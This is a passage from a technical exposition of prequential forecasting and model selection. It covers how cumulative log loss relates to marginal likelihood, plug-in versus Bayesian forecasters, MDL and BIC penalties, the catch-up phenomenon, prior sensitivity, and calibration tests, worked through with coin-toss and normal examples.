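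A gentler repair is to pretend to have seen some extra data. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* uses the estimate

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{ones so far} + \lambda}{\text{tosses so far} + 2\lambda}.$$

This is the raw plug-in when λ = 0 and Laplace's rule when λ = 1. A plug-in forecaster with one imaginary 0 and one imaginary 1 therefore makes exactly the same forecasts here as a Bayesian. The tutorial recommends λ = 1/2 for its behaviour in long sequences. On these eight tosses, λ = 1/2 loses 5.802 nats, more than the fixed forecast of 1/2, so with this little data the choice of λ is enough to change which forecaster wins.

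Plug-in and Bayesian forecasts rarely match exactly like this. In the normal example, the Bayesian forecast has a variance above 1, but every distribution in the model has a variance of 1, so no estimate of the mean can reproduce the Bayesian forecast.

The infinite loss is partly due to the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the raw plug-in with a first forecast of 1/2 still has the largest total loss, but it is only 2.24, compared with 2.00 for the fixed 1/2 and 1.95 for Laplace's rule.

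### Why log losses add up to a likelihood

The product of the probabilities that Laplace's rule gave to the actual outcomes is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac35 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac57 \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac{1}{252},$$

and ln 252 = 5.529. We can get the same number without making any forecasts. With the uniform prior, the marginal likelihood of the eight tosses is

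$$\int_0^1 \theta^6(1-\theta)^2\,d\theta = \frac{6!\,2!}{9!} = \frac{1}{252}.$$

To see why the two agree, start with a fixed joint distribution *p*. Its likelihood is the product of its one-step forecasts, by the chain rule of probability that also links the prequential principle to the likelihood principle. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}) = -\ln p(x_{1:n}).$$

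The cumulative log loss of a fixed joint distribution therefore equals its negative log likelihood. For the fixed forecast of 1/2, this is −ln(1/256), or 5.545 nats.

A Bayesian forecaster needs one more step. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior after *i* observations is

$$\pi_i(\theta) = \frac{p(x_{1:i} \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{m(x_{1:i})},$$

where *m* is the marginal likelihood. Putting this into the formula for the Bayesian forecast gives

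$$p_{\text{Bayes}}(x_{i+1} \mid x_{1:i}) = \frac{\int p(x_{1:i+1} \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta}{m(x_{1:i})} = \frac{m(x_{1:i+1})}{m(x_{1:i})}.$$

When these ratios are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the next denominator. The first denominator is the probability of having seen nothing yet, which is 1, so the product is *m*(*x*₁:ₙ) and the cumulative log loss is −ln *m*(*x*₁:ₙ). In effect, the Bayesian forecaster uses a single joint distribution, the average of all those in the model, and fixes it before the data arrive.

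Dawid and Musio use this to reinterpret the Bayes factor, the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods that Bayesians use to update their odds. Its logarithm is the difference between the models' cumulative log losses. In the coin example the Bayes factor is 256/252, or 1.016, so someone who began with even odds would end with nearly even odds. Dawid likes this reading of likelihood because it doesn't require either model to be true.

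The identity is special to log loss. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) considers updating rules that weight each θ by some other loss. Adding a constant to that loss at every observation changes neither the posterior nor any forecast, but it does change the factor that rescales the posterior to a total of one, so that factor can no longer serve as evidence for or against the model. The paper recommends scoring the one-step-ahead forecasts with a proper scoring rule, since such shifts don't affect those scores. The analyst then has to compute and score each forecast in turn, because the total can't be obtained from the marginal likelihood as it can with log loss.

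### What the fitted likelihood does differently

Fitting the Bernoulli model to all eight tosses gives θ = 6/8 and a likelihood of (3/4)⁶(1/4)², whose negative logarithm is 4.499 nats. This loss is 1.05 nats lower than the loss from the fixed 1/2, whereas the loss from Laplace's rule, which uses the same model, was only 0.016 nats lower.

The chain rule also applies to the fitted model, so we can compare it term by term with the plug-in forecaster:

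$$\text{fitted: } \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, \hat\theta_n), \qquad \text{plug-in: } \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, \hat\theta_{i-1}).$$

The formulas differ only in the subscript on the estimate. The fitted sum uses $\hat\theta_n$, which depends on *xᵢ* itself and on everything after it. The fitted model gives the first toss a 3/4 probability of heads, but that estimate was calculated from the tosses, so it wasn't available before the first one.

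The fitted model and Laplace's rule have the same loss on the two 0s, because Laplace's rule happened to forecast 3/4 both times. The whole gap of 1.03 nats comes from the 1s, with 0.41 from the first toss alone. Most of the gap is thus the extra loss from forecasting before θ is known, which grows with the number of parameters.

No forecaster could match the fitted likelihood on every sequence. Any forecasting system assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible sequences of eight tosses, by multiplying its forecasts along the sequence, and these probabilities must add up to 1. If we instead fit θ separately to each sequence and add up the fitted likelihoods, the total is 4.2.

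*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls the plug-in scheme "honest", but it can be only partly so. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (2025) studies models of repeated choices in which a "mixing distribution" describes how tastes vary from person to person. For any given mixing distribution, a person's contribution to the log likelihood exactly equals the cumulative score from forecasting each of their choices from their earlier ones. This is the Bayesian identity again, with the mixing distribution as the prior.

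In practice, the analyst estimates the mixing distribution by maximising that likelihood over all the choices. Each forecast then infers a person's tastes from their earlier choices only, but relies on a population estimate that also uses later choices. The distortion is probably small with thousands of people and a few population parameters. It would be more worrying with a flexible mixing distribution fitted to a few dozen people. To remove the hindsight, the analyst would have to re-estimate the mixing distribution as the choices came in.

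### Wrong parameters, right forecasts

Statisticians usually want estimates to be consistent, meaning that they approach the true values as data accumulate. Dawid's slides (Academia Sinica, 2013) include an example in which no parameter estimate is consistent, but the forecasts still become right.

Every observation has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and every pair of observations has the same correlation ρ, here taken to be positive. Imagine a laboratory scale that someone zeroes slightly wrongly in the morning and then uses all day to weigh one object. Every reading contains the same zeroing error, plus a fresh error of its own:

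$$X_i = M + E_i, \qquad M \sim N(\mu, \rho\sigma^2), \qquad E_i \sim N(0, (1-\rho)\sigma^2).$$

*M* is the object's true weight μ plus the day's zeroing error. As readings from the same day accumulate, their average approaches *M*, so they can't separate μ from the zeroing error. Their spread depends only on the variance of the fresh errors, (1 − ρ)σ². Maximum likelihood therefore gets all three parameters wrong in the limit. It estimates μ by the average and σ² by a figure that approaches (1 − ρ)σ². It estimates ρ as zero, because one day's readings look just like independent readings around *M*.

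Now consider someone who knows μ, σ² and ρ and wants to forecast the next reading after seeing *n* of them. For normal quantities, precisions (one over the variance) add up. Before the data, the precision of *M* is 1/(ρσ²), and each reading adds 1/((1 − ρ)σ²). The variance of *M* after *n* readings is therefore

$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho\sigma^2} + \frac{n}{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}\right)^{-1} = \frac{\rho(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n\rho + 1 - \rho}.$$

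The next reading also has its own fresh error, so the variance of the ideal forecast is

$$(1-\rho)\sigma^2 + \frac{\rho(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n\rho + 1 - \rho}.$$

Its mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the average reading:

$$\bar{x}_n + \frac{(1-\rho)(\mu - \bar{x}_n)}{n\rho + 1 - \rho}.$$

The variance formula in the slides is missing the factor ρ(1 − ρ) in its second term. At *n* = 0, before any readings, the variance must be σ², but the printed formula gives 2.5σ² when ρ = 1/2. The conclusion still holds because the second term vanishes as *n* grows, with or without the factor.

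As *n* grows, the ideal forecast approaches a normal distribution centred on the average reading with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The plug-in forecaster approaches the same distribution, despite its three wrong estimates. For example, if μ = 0, σ² = 1, ρ = 1/2 and 99 readings average 1.2, the ideal forecast is *N*(1.188, 0.505). The plug-in forecast is close to *N*(1.2, 0.5), although it uses estimates of the mean, variance and correlation of about 1.2, 0.5 and 0 instead of the true 0, 1 and 0.5.

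Dawid calls a forecaster prequentially consistent if its forecasts come to agree with those of the true distribution. The example supports his view that forecasts can be a better target than parameters, because the data that would expose the wrong estimates never arrive. But it also shows that a forecaster can have a good record without having found the object's weight, and that someone who wanted the weight would discover this only by zeroing the scale again. The first forecast after that would be badly overconfident, with a variance of about 0.5, while the next reading, taken with a new zeroing error, would vary around μ with variance 1.

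### How this differs from cross-validation

In leave-one-out cross-validation, the analyst forecasts each observation from all the others. On a University of Cambridge web page, Dawid calls prequential analysis "a more generally applicable and interpretable alternative". The eight tosses partly illustrate what he means.

Under leave-one-out, each forecast uses seven tosses. When the toss left out is a 1, the other seven contain five 1s, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 a probability of 6/9. When it is a 0, the others contain six 1s, and the probability of a 1 rises to 7/9. The total losses are:

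| | Sequential | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1/2 | 5.545 | 5.545 |
| Laplace's rule | 5.529 | 5.441 |
| Raw plug-in | infinite | 5.911 |

The leave-one-out forecasts give heads a higher probability exactly when the coin came up tails. Anyone shown the eight forecasts could pick out the 0s without seeing the tosses, by looking for 7/9. This is an example of the indirect bias that Dawid objects to, and a sequential forecast cannot be used to identify its own outcome in this way. Here the effect on the total loss is small, and it happens to make the forecasts worse rather than better. But the eight losses depend on one another, so it would be a mistake to treat them as separate tests.

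When data are ordered in time, leave-one-out cross-validation uses later observations to predict earlier ones, such as Wednesday's weather to forecast Tuesday's. A sequential loss is easier to interpret because someone using the system could have incurred it.

The case for cross-validation is stronger when the data have no natural order. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) remarks that a predictive interpretation which depends on an arbitrary ordering would be a bit odd. The order doesn't affect the total log loss of a Bayesian forecaster who regards it as uninformative. For example, Laplace's rule has a total log loss of 5.529 nats on any arrangement of six 1s and two 0s. Under other scoring rules, the total does depend on the order. Laplace's rule has a total Brier score of 1.95 on the actual sequence, but 1.88 if the two 0s come last and 1.97 if they come first.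 Plug-in forecasters can be sensitive to the order even under log loss. An analyst who has to invent an order can average over several, but this requires running the loop once for each.

Averaging the losses over every order of the observations gives a form of cross-validation. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that the log marginal likelihood is equivalent to cross-validation with every possible number of observations left out. For the coin, we can compute the average loss of forecasting one toss from no others, from one other, and so on up to seven. The first of these eight averages is 0.693, the last is 0.680, and their sum is 5.529. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses only the last average, multiplied by eight.

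The sequential total includes forecasts made with hardly any data, while leave-one-out scores a system that has already seen almost all of it. Someone who only wants to know how well Laplace's rule will forecast the ninth toss has little reason to care that its first forecast was 1/2. Fong and Holmes suggest a compromise in which the analyst trains the system on part of the data before starting to add up the losses. This brings the score closer to the forecasts the user will receive, but the analyst has to decide how much training is enough, and eight tosses leave little data for it.

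## What the score charges for learning: complexity, priors and early mistakes

On the eight tosses, Laplace's rule lost 1.03 nats more than the coin fitted with hindsight. In well-behaved models this gap grows in a predictable way. A forecaster who has to learn *k* free parameters from *n* observations loses about

$$\frac{k}{2}\ln n$$

nats more than the fitted model. The cumulative score therefore penalises complicated models, although nobody added a penalty to it. Most objections to the score concern whether this penalty is the right size, and whether early mistakes should still count once the forecaster has learned.

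### Half a logarithm per parameter

The normal example with an unknown mean shows where the logarithm comes from. After *i* observations, the plug-in forecaster loses on average 1/(2*i*) nats more on the next one than someone who knows the true mean. Over the run, these extra losses add up to

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right) \approx \frac12\ln n + 0.29.$$

On average, the fitted mean scores another half nat better than the true mean. The formula leaves out both constants because they don't grow with *n*. Each additional parameter adds a sum of the same kind.

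*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric explanation of the gap between a Bayesian forecaster's fitted log-likelihood and its log marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is roughly the fitted likelihood multiplied by the width of the posterior and divided by the width of the prior. The posterior's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as much data halves it and adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the gap.

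For the eight tosses, ½ ln 8 is 1.04, almost exactly the gap of 1.03. This is partly luck. A fuller approximation for a Bayesian forecaster with one parameter is

$$\frac12\ln\frac{n}{2\pi} + \ln\frac{\sqrt{I(\hat\theta)}}{\pi(\hat\theta)},$$

where *I*(θ) is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply one observation distinguishes neighbouring values of θ. For a coin it is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), and the uniform prior density is 1 everywhere. With a fitted θ of 3/4, the two terms missing from ½ ln 8 are −0.92 and +0.84, which nearly cancel.

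The short formula is less accurate for other runs of eight tosses, where the gap is 0.90 nats for four heads and 2.20 for eight heads. For 80 tosses with 60 heads, the gap is 2.12, against a predicted 2.19. The formula is better at describing how the gap grows with the number of tosses than at giving its exact size.

With 1,000 observations, the penalty is about 3.5 nats per parameter, so a larger model scores better only if it improves the fitted log likelihood by more than about that much for each extra parameter. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) uses a penalty of one nat per parameter, regardless of the number of observations. Half of that nat corrects for how much fitting inflates the log likelihood on old data, and the other half accounts for the model's loss on new data.

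Dawid and Musio compare the two penalties on a model that fixes a normal mean at 0 and a larger one that leaves it free. If the mean really is 0, AIC chooses the larger model with probability 16 percent, even with unlimited data. A penalty of ½ ln *n* lowers this to 0.9 percent at 1,000 observations and toward zero as the sample grows. Statisticians call a criterion consistent if its probability of choosing the true model approaches 1 as the sample grows.

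### Could a cleverer forecaster avoid the charge?

Dawid calls a forecasting system *P* prequentially efficient for a model if no rival can gain on it indefinitely when the model is right. More exactly, for any rival *Q*, the difference in cumulative log loss

$$S^n(P) - S^n(Q)$$

must stay below some finite bound as *n* grows, with probability 1, for almost every value of θ.

A Bayesian forecaster whose prior covers all values of θ is efficient. Suppose Nature draws θ from the prior and then draws the outcomes from the model. For any rival chosen in advance, the ratio of the rival's likelihood to the Bayesian's then has an expected value of at most 1 at every step. By a standard inequality, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 100, a lead of about 4.6 nats, is at most 1 percent. An unlimited lead has probability zero under this setup, so the values of θ that give it a positive probability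 together have zero prior probability.

The word "almost" allows for lucky guesses. A forecaster who always announces 1/2 has nothing to learn if the coin is fair. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, this forecaster is about 3.2 nats ahead of Laplace's rule, and the lead keeps growing slowly. But if the coin is biased, the same forecaster falls behind by an amount proportional to *n*.

*On efficient probability forecasting systems* (Skouras and Dawid, 1999) concentrates on plug-in forecasters. In the normal example, plugging in the average of all past data keeps the expected loss within a fixed distance of the Bayesian's. Averaging only every second observation doubles the extra loss on the *i*th forecast to about 1/*i*, which adds a further ½ ln *n* to the expected loss over *n* forecasts.

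Efficiency matters because, if the model is right, two efficient forecasters based on it end with totals that differ by a bounded amount. A large difference between two models' totals therefore can't come from the choice between efficient ways of learning. A bounded difference can still decide a close comparison, as the choice of λ did on the eight tosses.

### Description length and BIC

The computer scientist Jorma Rissanen arrived at the same total through data compression. A code can represent an outcome of probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a forecaster's cumulative log loss, converted from nats to bits, is the length of the compressed data. Under Rissanen's minimum description length principle, the best model gives the shortest description.

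Rissanen's first version had two parts, a description of the fitted parameters and then the data encoded using them. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* recounts that the length of the first part depended on the code chosen for the parameters, and that there was no obvious way to choose that code. In 1984 Rissanen found that he could do without this part. In the predictive version, the receiver decodes the first observation, estimates the parameters exactly as the sender did, and uses the estimate to decode the next observation, so "no preamble is needed", as Rissanen put it. The two-part version also explains the size of the penalty for learning a parameter, since *n* observations can distinguish only about √*n* values of it, and specifying one of them takes ½ log₂ *n* bits.

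A third code, normalised maximum likelihood, gives every sequence the same charge. For eight tosses, it turns the fitted likelihoods of the 256 possible sequences into probabilities by dividing each by their total, about 4.2, which makes the charge 1.45 nats. No other forecaster has a smaller worst-case charge. Under Laplace's rule, the charge ranges from 0.90 to 2.20 nats, depending on the sequence. But unlike Laplace's rule, which can be stopped at any time, the normalised code requires the number of tosses to be fixed in advance.

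The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the penalty for learning, (*k*/2) ln *n*, directly to the loss of the fitted model. On the eight tosses this gives 5.538 nats, close to the 5.529 of Laplace's rule and just below the 5.545 of the fixed 1/2. BIC is easy to compute because it needs no forecasts, but the only information it uses about a model is its best fit and its number of parameters. Lotfi and colleagues call it a crude approximation for this reason. It can be very inaccurate for models where the data hardly determine some of the parameters.

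### What changes if the model is wrong

So far the model has contained the true distribution. Grünwald and de Rooij, in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, worked out what a plug-in forecaster pays if it doesn't. They consider one-parameter models from the exponential family, which includes the Poisson, the geometric and the normal with a known variance. Compared with the best distribution in the model, the plug-in forecaster's expected extra loss is

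$$\frac12\,\frac{\text{variance of the data}}{\text{variance under the best distribution in the model}}\,\ln n,$$

plus a bounded amount. The variances are those of the quantity that the model averages to estimate its parameter, which in these three cases is the observation itself.

The normal example confirms the formula. Suppose the model fixes the variance at 1 but the true variance is σ². After *i* observations, the average has expected squared error σ²/*i*, so estimating the mean adds σ²/(2*i*) to the expected loss of the next plug-in forecast. These additions sum to about ½σ² ln *n*. The Bayesian forecast *N*(*x̄*, 1 + 1/*i*) has expected squared error σ²(1 + 1/*i*), and dividing by the forecast variance removes the factor 1 + 1/*i*. Its expected extra loss is therefore ½ ln(1 + 1/*i*) whatever σ² is, and the total stays near ½ ln *n*.

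This can bias a comparison between models. For counts with a mean of 4, a Poisson distribution has a variance of 4 and a geometric distribution has a variance of 20. A plug-in forecaster's extra loss from learning the mean is five times the usual amount if it uses the Poisson model on geometric counts, but only a fifth of the usual amount if it uses the geometric model on Poisson counts. The plug-in score favours the geometric model in both cases.

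The discount hardly matters when there is plenty of data. When the counts are Poisson, the geometric model loses about 0.4 nats more per observation because of its shape, whereas its discount is only 0.4 ln *n* in total. But when there are few data or the models are more alike, the discount can determine which model is selected. In experiments, Grünwald and de Rooij found that errors declined more slowly when models were selected by plug-in scores than when they were selected by other methods.

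They conjectured that no estimator restricted to distributions inside the model could avoid the problem. *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* (2010) describes a "slightly squashed" plug-in forecast that uses distributions just outside the model and brings the extra loss back to ½ ln *n*. This keeps most of the convenience of plug-in forecasting. It doesn't correct a wrong model, and the result concerns one-parameter families rather than the large models for which people most want a plug-in method that needs little computation.

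### Early losses can hide the better forecaster

Suppose the true mean of some normal data is 0.05 and the variance is 1. One forecaster always assumes a mean of 0, and the other estimates it. After about 400 observations, the second forecaster's predictions are better on average. But its earlier predictions were worse, so its expected total score doesn't catch up until about observation 3,500. For the roughly 3,000 observations in between, the first forecaster has the better expected total, even though the second is the better one to use for the next prediction.

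van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call this the catch-up phenomenon. They demonstrate it on the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, treating each character as an outcome. One Bayesian forecaster predicts a character from the one before, and the other uses the two before. The second has far more probabilities to learn. The simpler forecaster is better for about the first 100,000 characters and builds up a lead of some 40,000 bits. The totals draw level only at about 310,000. In between, the forecaster with the longer memory gains about 0.19 bits per character while still trailing overall.

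Averaging the two forecasters by posterior probability doesn't solve this, because the weights depend on the same totals. If both start with equal weights, the average's total score is never more than one bit worse than that of the better forecaster. But at 100,000 characters, the odds against the longer-memory forecaster are about 2 to the power of 40,000 to one, so the average keeps following the simpler one's predictions for another 210,000 characters.

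van Erven and colleagues propose putting the prior on schedules instead, such as "use the simple forecaster up to character 100,000 and the other one after that". They call the resulting mixture the switch distribution. A rough calculation shows why it is cheap. If the analyst allows one switch at any of 500,000 points and considers them equally likely, the best schedule costs at most 19 bits more than it would if someone had revealed the switch point in advance. That is tiny compared with 40,000 bits. Their actual prior allows many switches among many models, and the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of observations times the number of models.

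The proposal also addresses an old conflict between AIC and BIC. If one of the candidate models is true, BIC and prequential selection usually select it, but AIC may not. If none is true and larger models keep getting closer to the truth, AIC often forecasts better, and the prequential method can learn more slowly by a factor that grows like ln *n*. van Erven and colleagues prove that the switch distribution is consistent under fairly broad conditions and learns at the best possible rate in several problems of the second kind, including estimating a density with histograms. Some of these guarantees apply to performance averaged over a run, not to performance at each sample size.

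Switching is a convincing answer for someone who wants good forecasts, but it doesn't settle which of the original models is better, because that depends on when one asks. The simple forecaster was the right choice for anyone who had to use a single one for the first 200,000 characters of the novel, and the total correctly reflects this. But the total doesn't show which forecaster will do better on character 200,001. Giving less weight to old losses also helps with that, but it discards evidence that may still be relevant. Here the novel's style need not have changed, since the longer-memory forecaster improved just from having more text to learn from.

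### Paying for a vague prior

Some of the early loss comes from the prior rather than the number of parameters. Suppose an analyst forecasts normal data with variance 1 and an unknown mean, using a prior for the mean centred on 0 with standard deviation *s*. The first forecast then has variance 1 + *s*². If the first observation is small, widening the prior from *s* = 10 to *s* = 100 adds about 2.3 nats to the first loss, although the two priors soon give almost identical forecasts. The penalty grows without limit as *s* increases.

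Fong and Holmes show how this can reverse a comparison. They generated 100 observations from a straight line plus noise, then compared constant, linear and quadratic models. They gave every coefficient except the intercept a prior with the same standard deviation. They also scored the models with losses from an initial training period excluded. The table gives log losses in nats. The last two columns are averages over random splits, rescaled to 100 observations.

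| Prior standard deviation | Model | No training period | After 10 observations | After 90 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | 158.82 | 153.80 | 153.06 |
| 1 | Line (true) | 156.26 | 150.77 | 149.34 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 157.80 | 151.90 | 149.50 |
| 100 | Constant | 158.82 | 153.80 | 153.06 |
| 100 | Line (true) | 160.81 | 150.91 | 149.35 |
| 100 | Quadratic | 166.93 | 152.30 | 149.53 |

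With the wider prior and no training period, the constant scores best. The wider prior worsens the line's score by 4.55 nats and the quadratic's by 9.13, close to ln 100 = 4.61 for each coefficient. This effect stays fixed while the penalty for extra parameters grows with ln *n*, so, as Dawid and Musio point out, it is typically negligible in the long run. At 100 observations, however, the growing part of the penalty is only 2.3 nats per parameter, half the effect of the wider prior here.

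Lotfi and colleagues make a broader criticism. They accept that the marginal likelihood is sensitive to the prior, since it is supposed to measure how well the prior predicted the data. They object when people use it to judge how well the fitted model will predict new data.

In their main example, a sum of sine and cosine waves up to order 9 generates the data. They compare a model of order 9 with one of order 3, using the same fairly wide prior on every coefficient. With 100 observations, the log marginal likelihood is 53.8 for the simpler model and 28.9 for the larger one (higher is better). Yet the larger model forecasts better once it has seen about 50 observations. Its log marginal likelihood doesn't overtake the simpler model's until there are 297. When they instead gave the higher-order waves narrower priors, to match how they had generated the data, the order-9 model did well at both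 small and large sample sizes. The larger model's low score therefore came from a prior that made large high-frequency waves likely, rather than from the number of orders.

They propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early terms and keeps the rest. With the first 84 of the 100 terms dropped, the larger model scores higher. The printed scores are 28.9 and 11.45, but the first is probably a mistake. It is identical to that model's score on all 100 observations, and at their noise level even 16 perfect forecasts could score only about 22. The larger model's advantage is still believable, since it agrees with their curves of forecast quality.

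They also ranked 25 neural networks for classifying images. The marginal likelihood could correlate negatively with accuracy on new images when the prior was wide, but the conditional version correlated positively. This is weaker evidence against the marginal likelihood itself, because they had to approximate it with a method that they say penalises large networks too heavily.

Dropping early terms is a sensible fix, and in the table, dropping the first ten is enough to restore the right ranking. But it is hard to say how many to drop. Fong and Holmes suggest training on 10 or 50 percent of the data as reasonable defaults, and say that the choice depends on the situation. Training on more data also leaves less evidence for comparing the models. After 90 observations, the line leads the quadratic by less than 0.02 nats on the remaining ten, before rescaling.

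Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, raises a more basic problem. One model may have a prior that suits the data but contain no distribution very close to the truth, while another has a poor prior but contains a closer distribution. The first then forecasts better early on, and the second forecasts better later. Wherever the scoring starts, the total may still include enough of the early period to favour the first model. A conditional score still sums over several stages of learning, so it can differ from the quality of the final forecast.

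An analyst can avoid relying on a single prior in two ways. *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison* (2026) recommends repeating the comparison with reasonable alternatives, because every prior influences the result. If the ranking changes, the analyst learns only that the data don't settle the matter without further assumptions. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) reports the view that analysts should average the models instead of choosing between them. Averaging avoids discarding a good model too early, but, as the example of the novel showed, it can give that model almost no weight for a very long time.

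### Priors with no first forecast

An improper prior has an infinite total, so it isn't a probability distribution. The usual example spreads θ evenly over the whole number line with some constant density *c*. Bayesians often use such priors to express ignorance, and this usually causes no trouble for estimation because *c* cancels in the posterior. But *c* remains in the marginal likelihood, so doubling it in one model doubles that model's marginal likelihood, and neither the data nor the prior opinion determines *c*.

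Dawid and Musio's solution is to change the scoring rule. They use the Hyvärinen score, which for a forecast density *q* is

$$S_H(x, q) = 2\,\frac{d^2}{dx^2}\ln q(x) + \left(\frac{d}{dx}\ln q(x)\right)^2.$$

Multiplying *q* by a constant adds a constant to ln *q*, and taking derivatives removes it. For a normal forecast with mean *m* and variance *v*, the score is ((*x* − *m*)² − 2*v*)/*v*². With a prior standard deviation of 100 and a small first observation, the first forecast scores about −0.0002, whereas its log loss is 5.5 nats. An extremely vague forecast therefore receives almost no penalty, but a sharp, accurate forecast would receive a much lower, and so better, score.

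Unlike log loss, this score gives different totals depending on whether one scores all the data jointly or one observation at a time. In a linear model with known variance, joint scoring is equivalent to AIC, so it is inconsistent, and its error rate in the zero-mean example stays at 16 percent. Scoring one observation at a time favours the smaller of two true models by an amount that grows like ln *n*, so it selects consistently. This is one of the best arguments for the sequential approach, because the rule and the prior are the same in both cases.

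In their *Rejoinder to "Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules"* (2015), Dawid and Musio concede that many other rules would also remove the constant and that they have no clear theoretical grounds for preferring one. They also accept that such rules can't handle the Laplace distribution, whose density has no derivatives at its peak. Counts and categories need a different set of rules, which *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (2017) discusses.

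With a flat prior, a linear model with *p* coefficients has no usable forecast until it has seen *p* observations, and changing the scoring rule doesn't fix this. To compare models of different sizes, the analyst therefore has to start scoring them at the same observation or add a joint score for the early observations.

### When the order is arbitrary

An arbitrary order doesn't change the total log loss of a Bayesian forecaster who treats the order as uninformative. Fong and Holmes's link with cross-validation means that, for 100 observations, a single integral, the marginal likelihood, combines the scores from more than 10³⁰ splits into training and test sets.

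They also prove that, within a broad class of scores built from a Bayesian's updating rule, only log loss is unaffected by the order of the observations. Using the Hyvärinen score to fix the improper-prior problem therefore makes the total depend on the order again. For example, suppose three observations come from a normal distribution with variance 1, the prior on the mean is flat, and scoring starts with the second observation. The Hyvärinen total is 1.67 for the order 0, 0, 3 and 0.92 for the order 3, 0, 0, while the log loss is 5.39 nats in both orders.

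Dropping early terms has the same effect, because the order then determines which observations count. If we ignore the first four of the eight tosses, Laplace's rule loses 2.53 nats on the rest, less than the 2.77 lost by the fixed forecast of 1/2. If the two 0s had come last, Laplace's rule would have lost 3.92, more than the fixed forecast. Fong and Holmes address this by averaging over random splits, up to a million of them in their regression example. The repeated fitting is quick for a straight line but very slow for a model that takes a day to fit.

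Rissanen suggested using the order that gives the shortest code. Grünwald and de Rooij show that this wouldn't correct the distorted charge for wrong models. Rissanen's suggestion also lets the analyst choose the order after seeing the outcomes, which brings back some of the hindsight that sequential scoring was meant to exclude. Averaging over orders avoids this hindsight, but it would be a mistake for data that arrive over time, because it would hide any change between the beginning and end of the record.

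## Testing one forecaster against the outcomes

A cumulative score can rank two forecasters, but it says little about a single one. An average Brier score of 0.21 is the best anyone can expect on a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, but it would be terrible for forecasts of whether the sun will rise. To judge a single forecaster, we need a standard that comes from the forecasts. Someone who gives a 70 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days implies both that it will rain on about seventy of them and roughly how far the count may differ from seventy.

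### Calibration, overall and on chosen days

Dawid and Vovk apply the calibration condition to subsequences as well as to the whole record. Let *sᵢ* be 1 if the judge includes day *i* and 0 if not, where the judge decides before seeing that day's outcome. The forecasts are calibrated on the chosen days if

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i (x_i - p_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i} \to 0$$

whenever the judge keeps choosing days indefinitely. Including every day gives overall calibration. The judge may instead choose Sundays, days after a storm, or days on which the forecast was 0.3. Choosing the wet days after the event would make almost any forecaster fail.

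Real records are finite, so we need to know how large a gap chance could produce. If the forecasts are right, outcome *i* has variance *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), and the statistic

$$Z = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

is approximately standard normal. Suppose it rains on 60 of 100 days with a forecast of 0.7. The total error is 60 − 70 = −10 and the total variance is 100 × 0.21 = 21, so *Z* = −10/√21 = −2.18. Correct forecasts would produce a value at least this far from zero about 3 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that the forecaster predicts rain too often, though not overwhelming. When the forecasts vary from day to day, the judge should fix the total variance in advance instead of the number of days, as in Dawid and Vovk's general result.

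Errors in opposite directions can cancel in *Z*. Suppose it rained on 70 of the 100 days, so *Z* = 0, and the barometer was falling on 50 of the mornings and rising on the other 50. If it rained on 42 of the days with a falling barometer and 28 of the days with a rising one, *Z* is 2.16 for the first group and −2.16 for the second. Values from separate groups behave as if independent, so the judge can add their squares and compare the total, 9.33, with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Correct forecasts would give a total this large less than 1 percent of the time, so the judge can conclude that the forecaster ignored the barometer.

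The judge has to choose the groups in advance. With twenty separate groups and a 5 percent test on each, a perfect forecaster has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one.

Meteorologists often group days by the announced probability of rain, such as 0.1 or 0.2, and plot the share of days in each group on which it rained. The result is called a reliability diagram, and calibrated forecasts lie near its diagonal. The mathematician Mark Davis reproduces the diagram for the Chicago forecaster's 2,820 forecasts in *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* and thinks nobody can doubt that this forecaster was doing a good job. However, the diagram can't show whether the forecast for any particular day was good. Dawid also warned in 1982 that calibration is only a minimal requirement, since a forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain would meet it too.

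### Forecasts of a whole distribution

For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the judge can convert each outcome into the probability that the forecast had given to a value no larger than it:

$$u_i = F_i(x_i),$$

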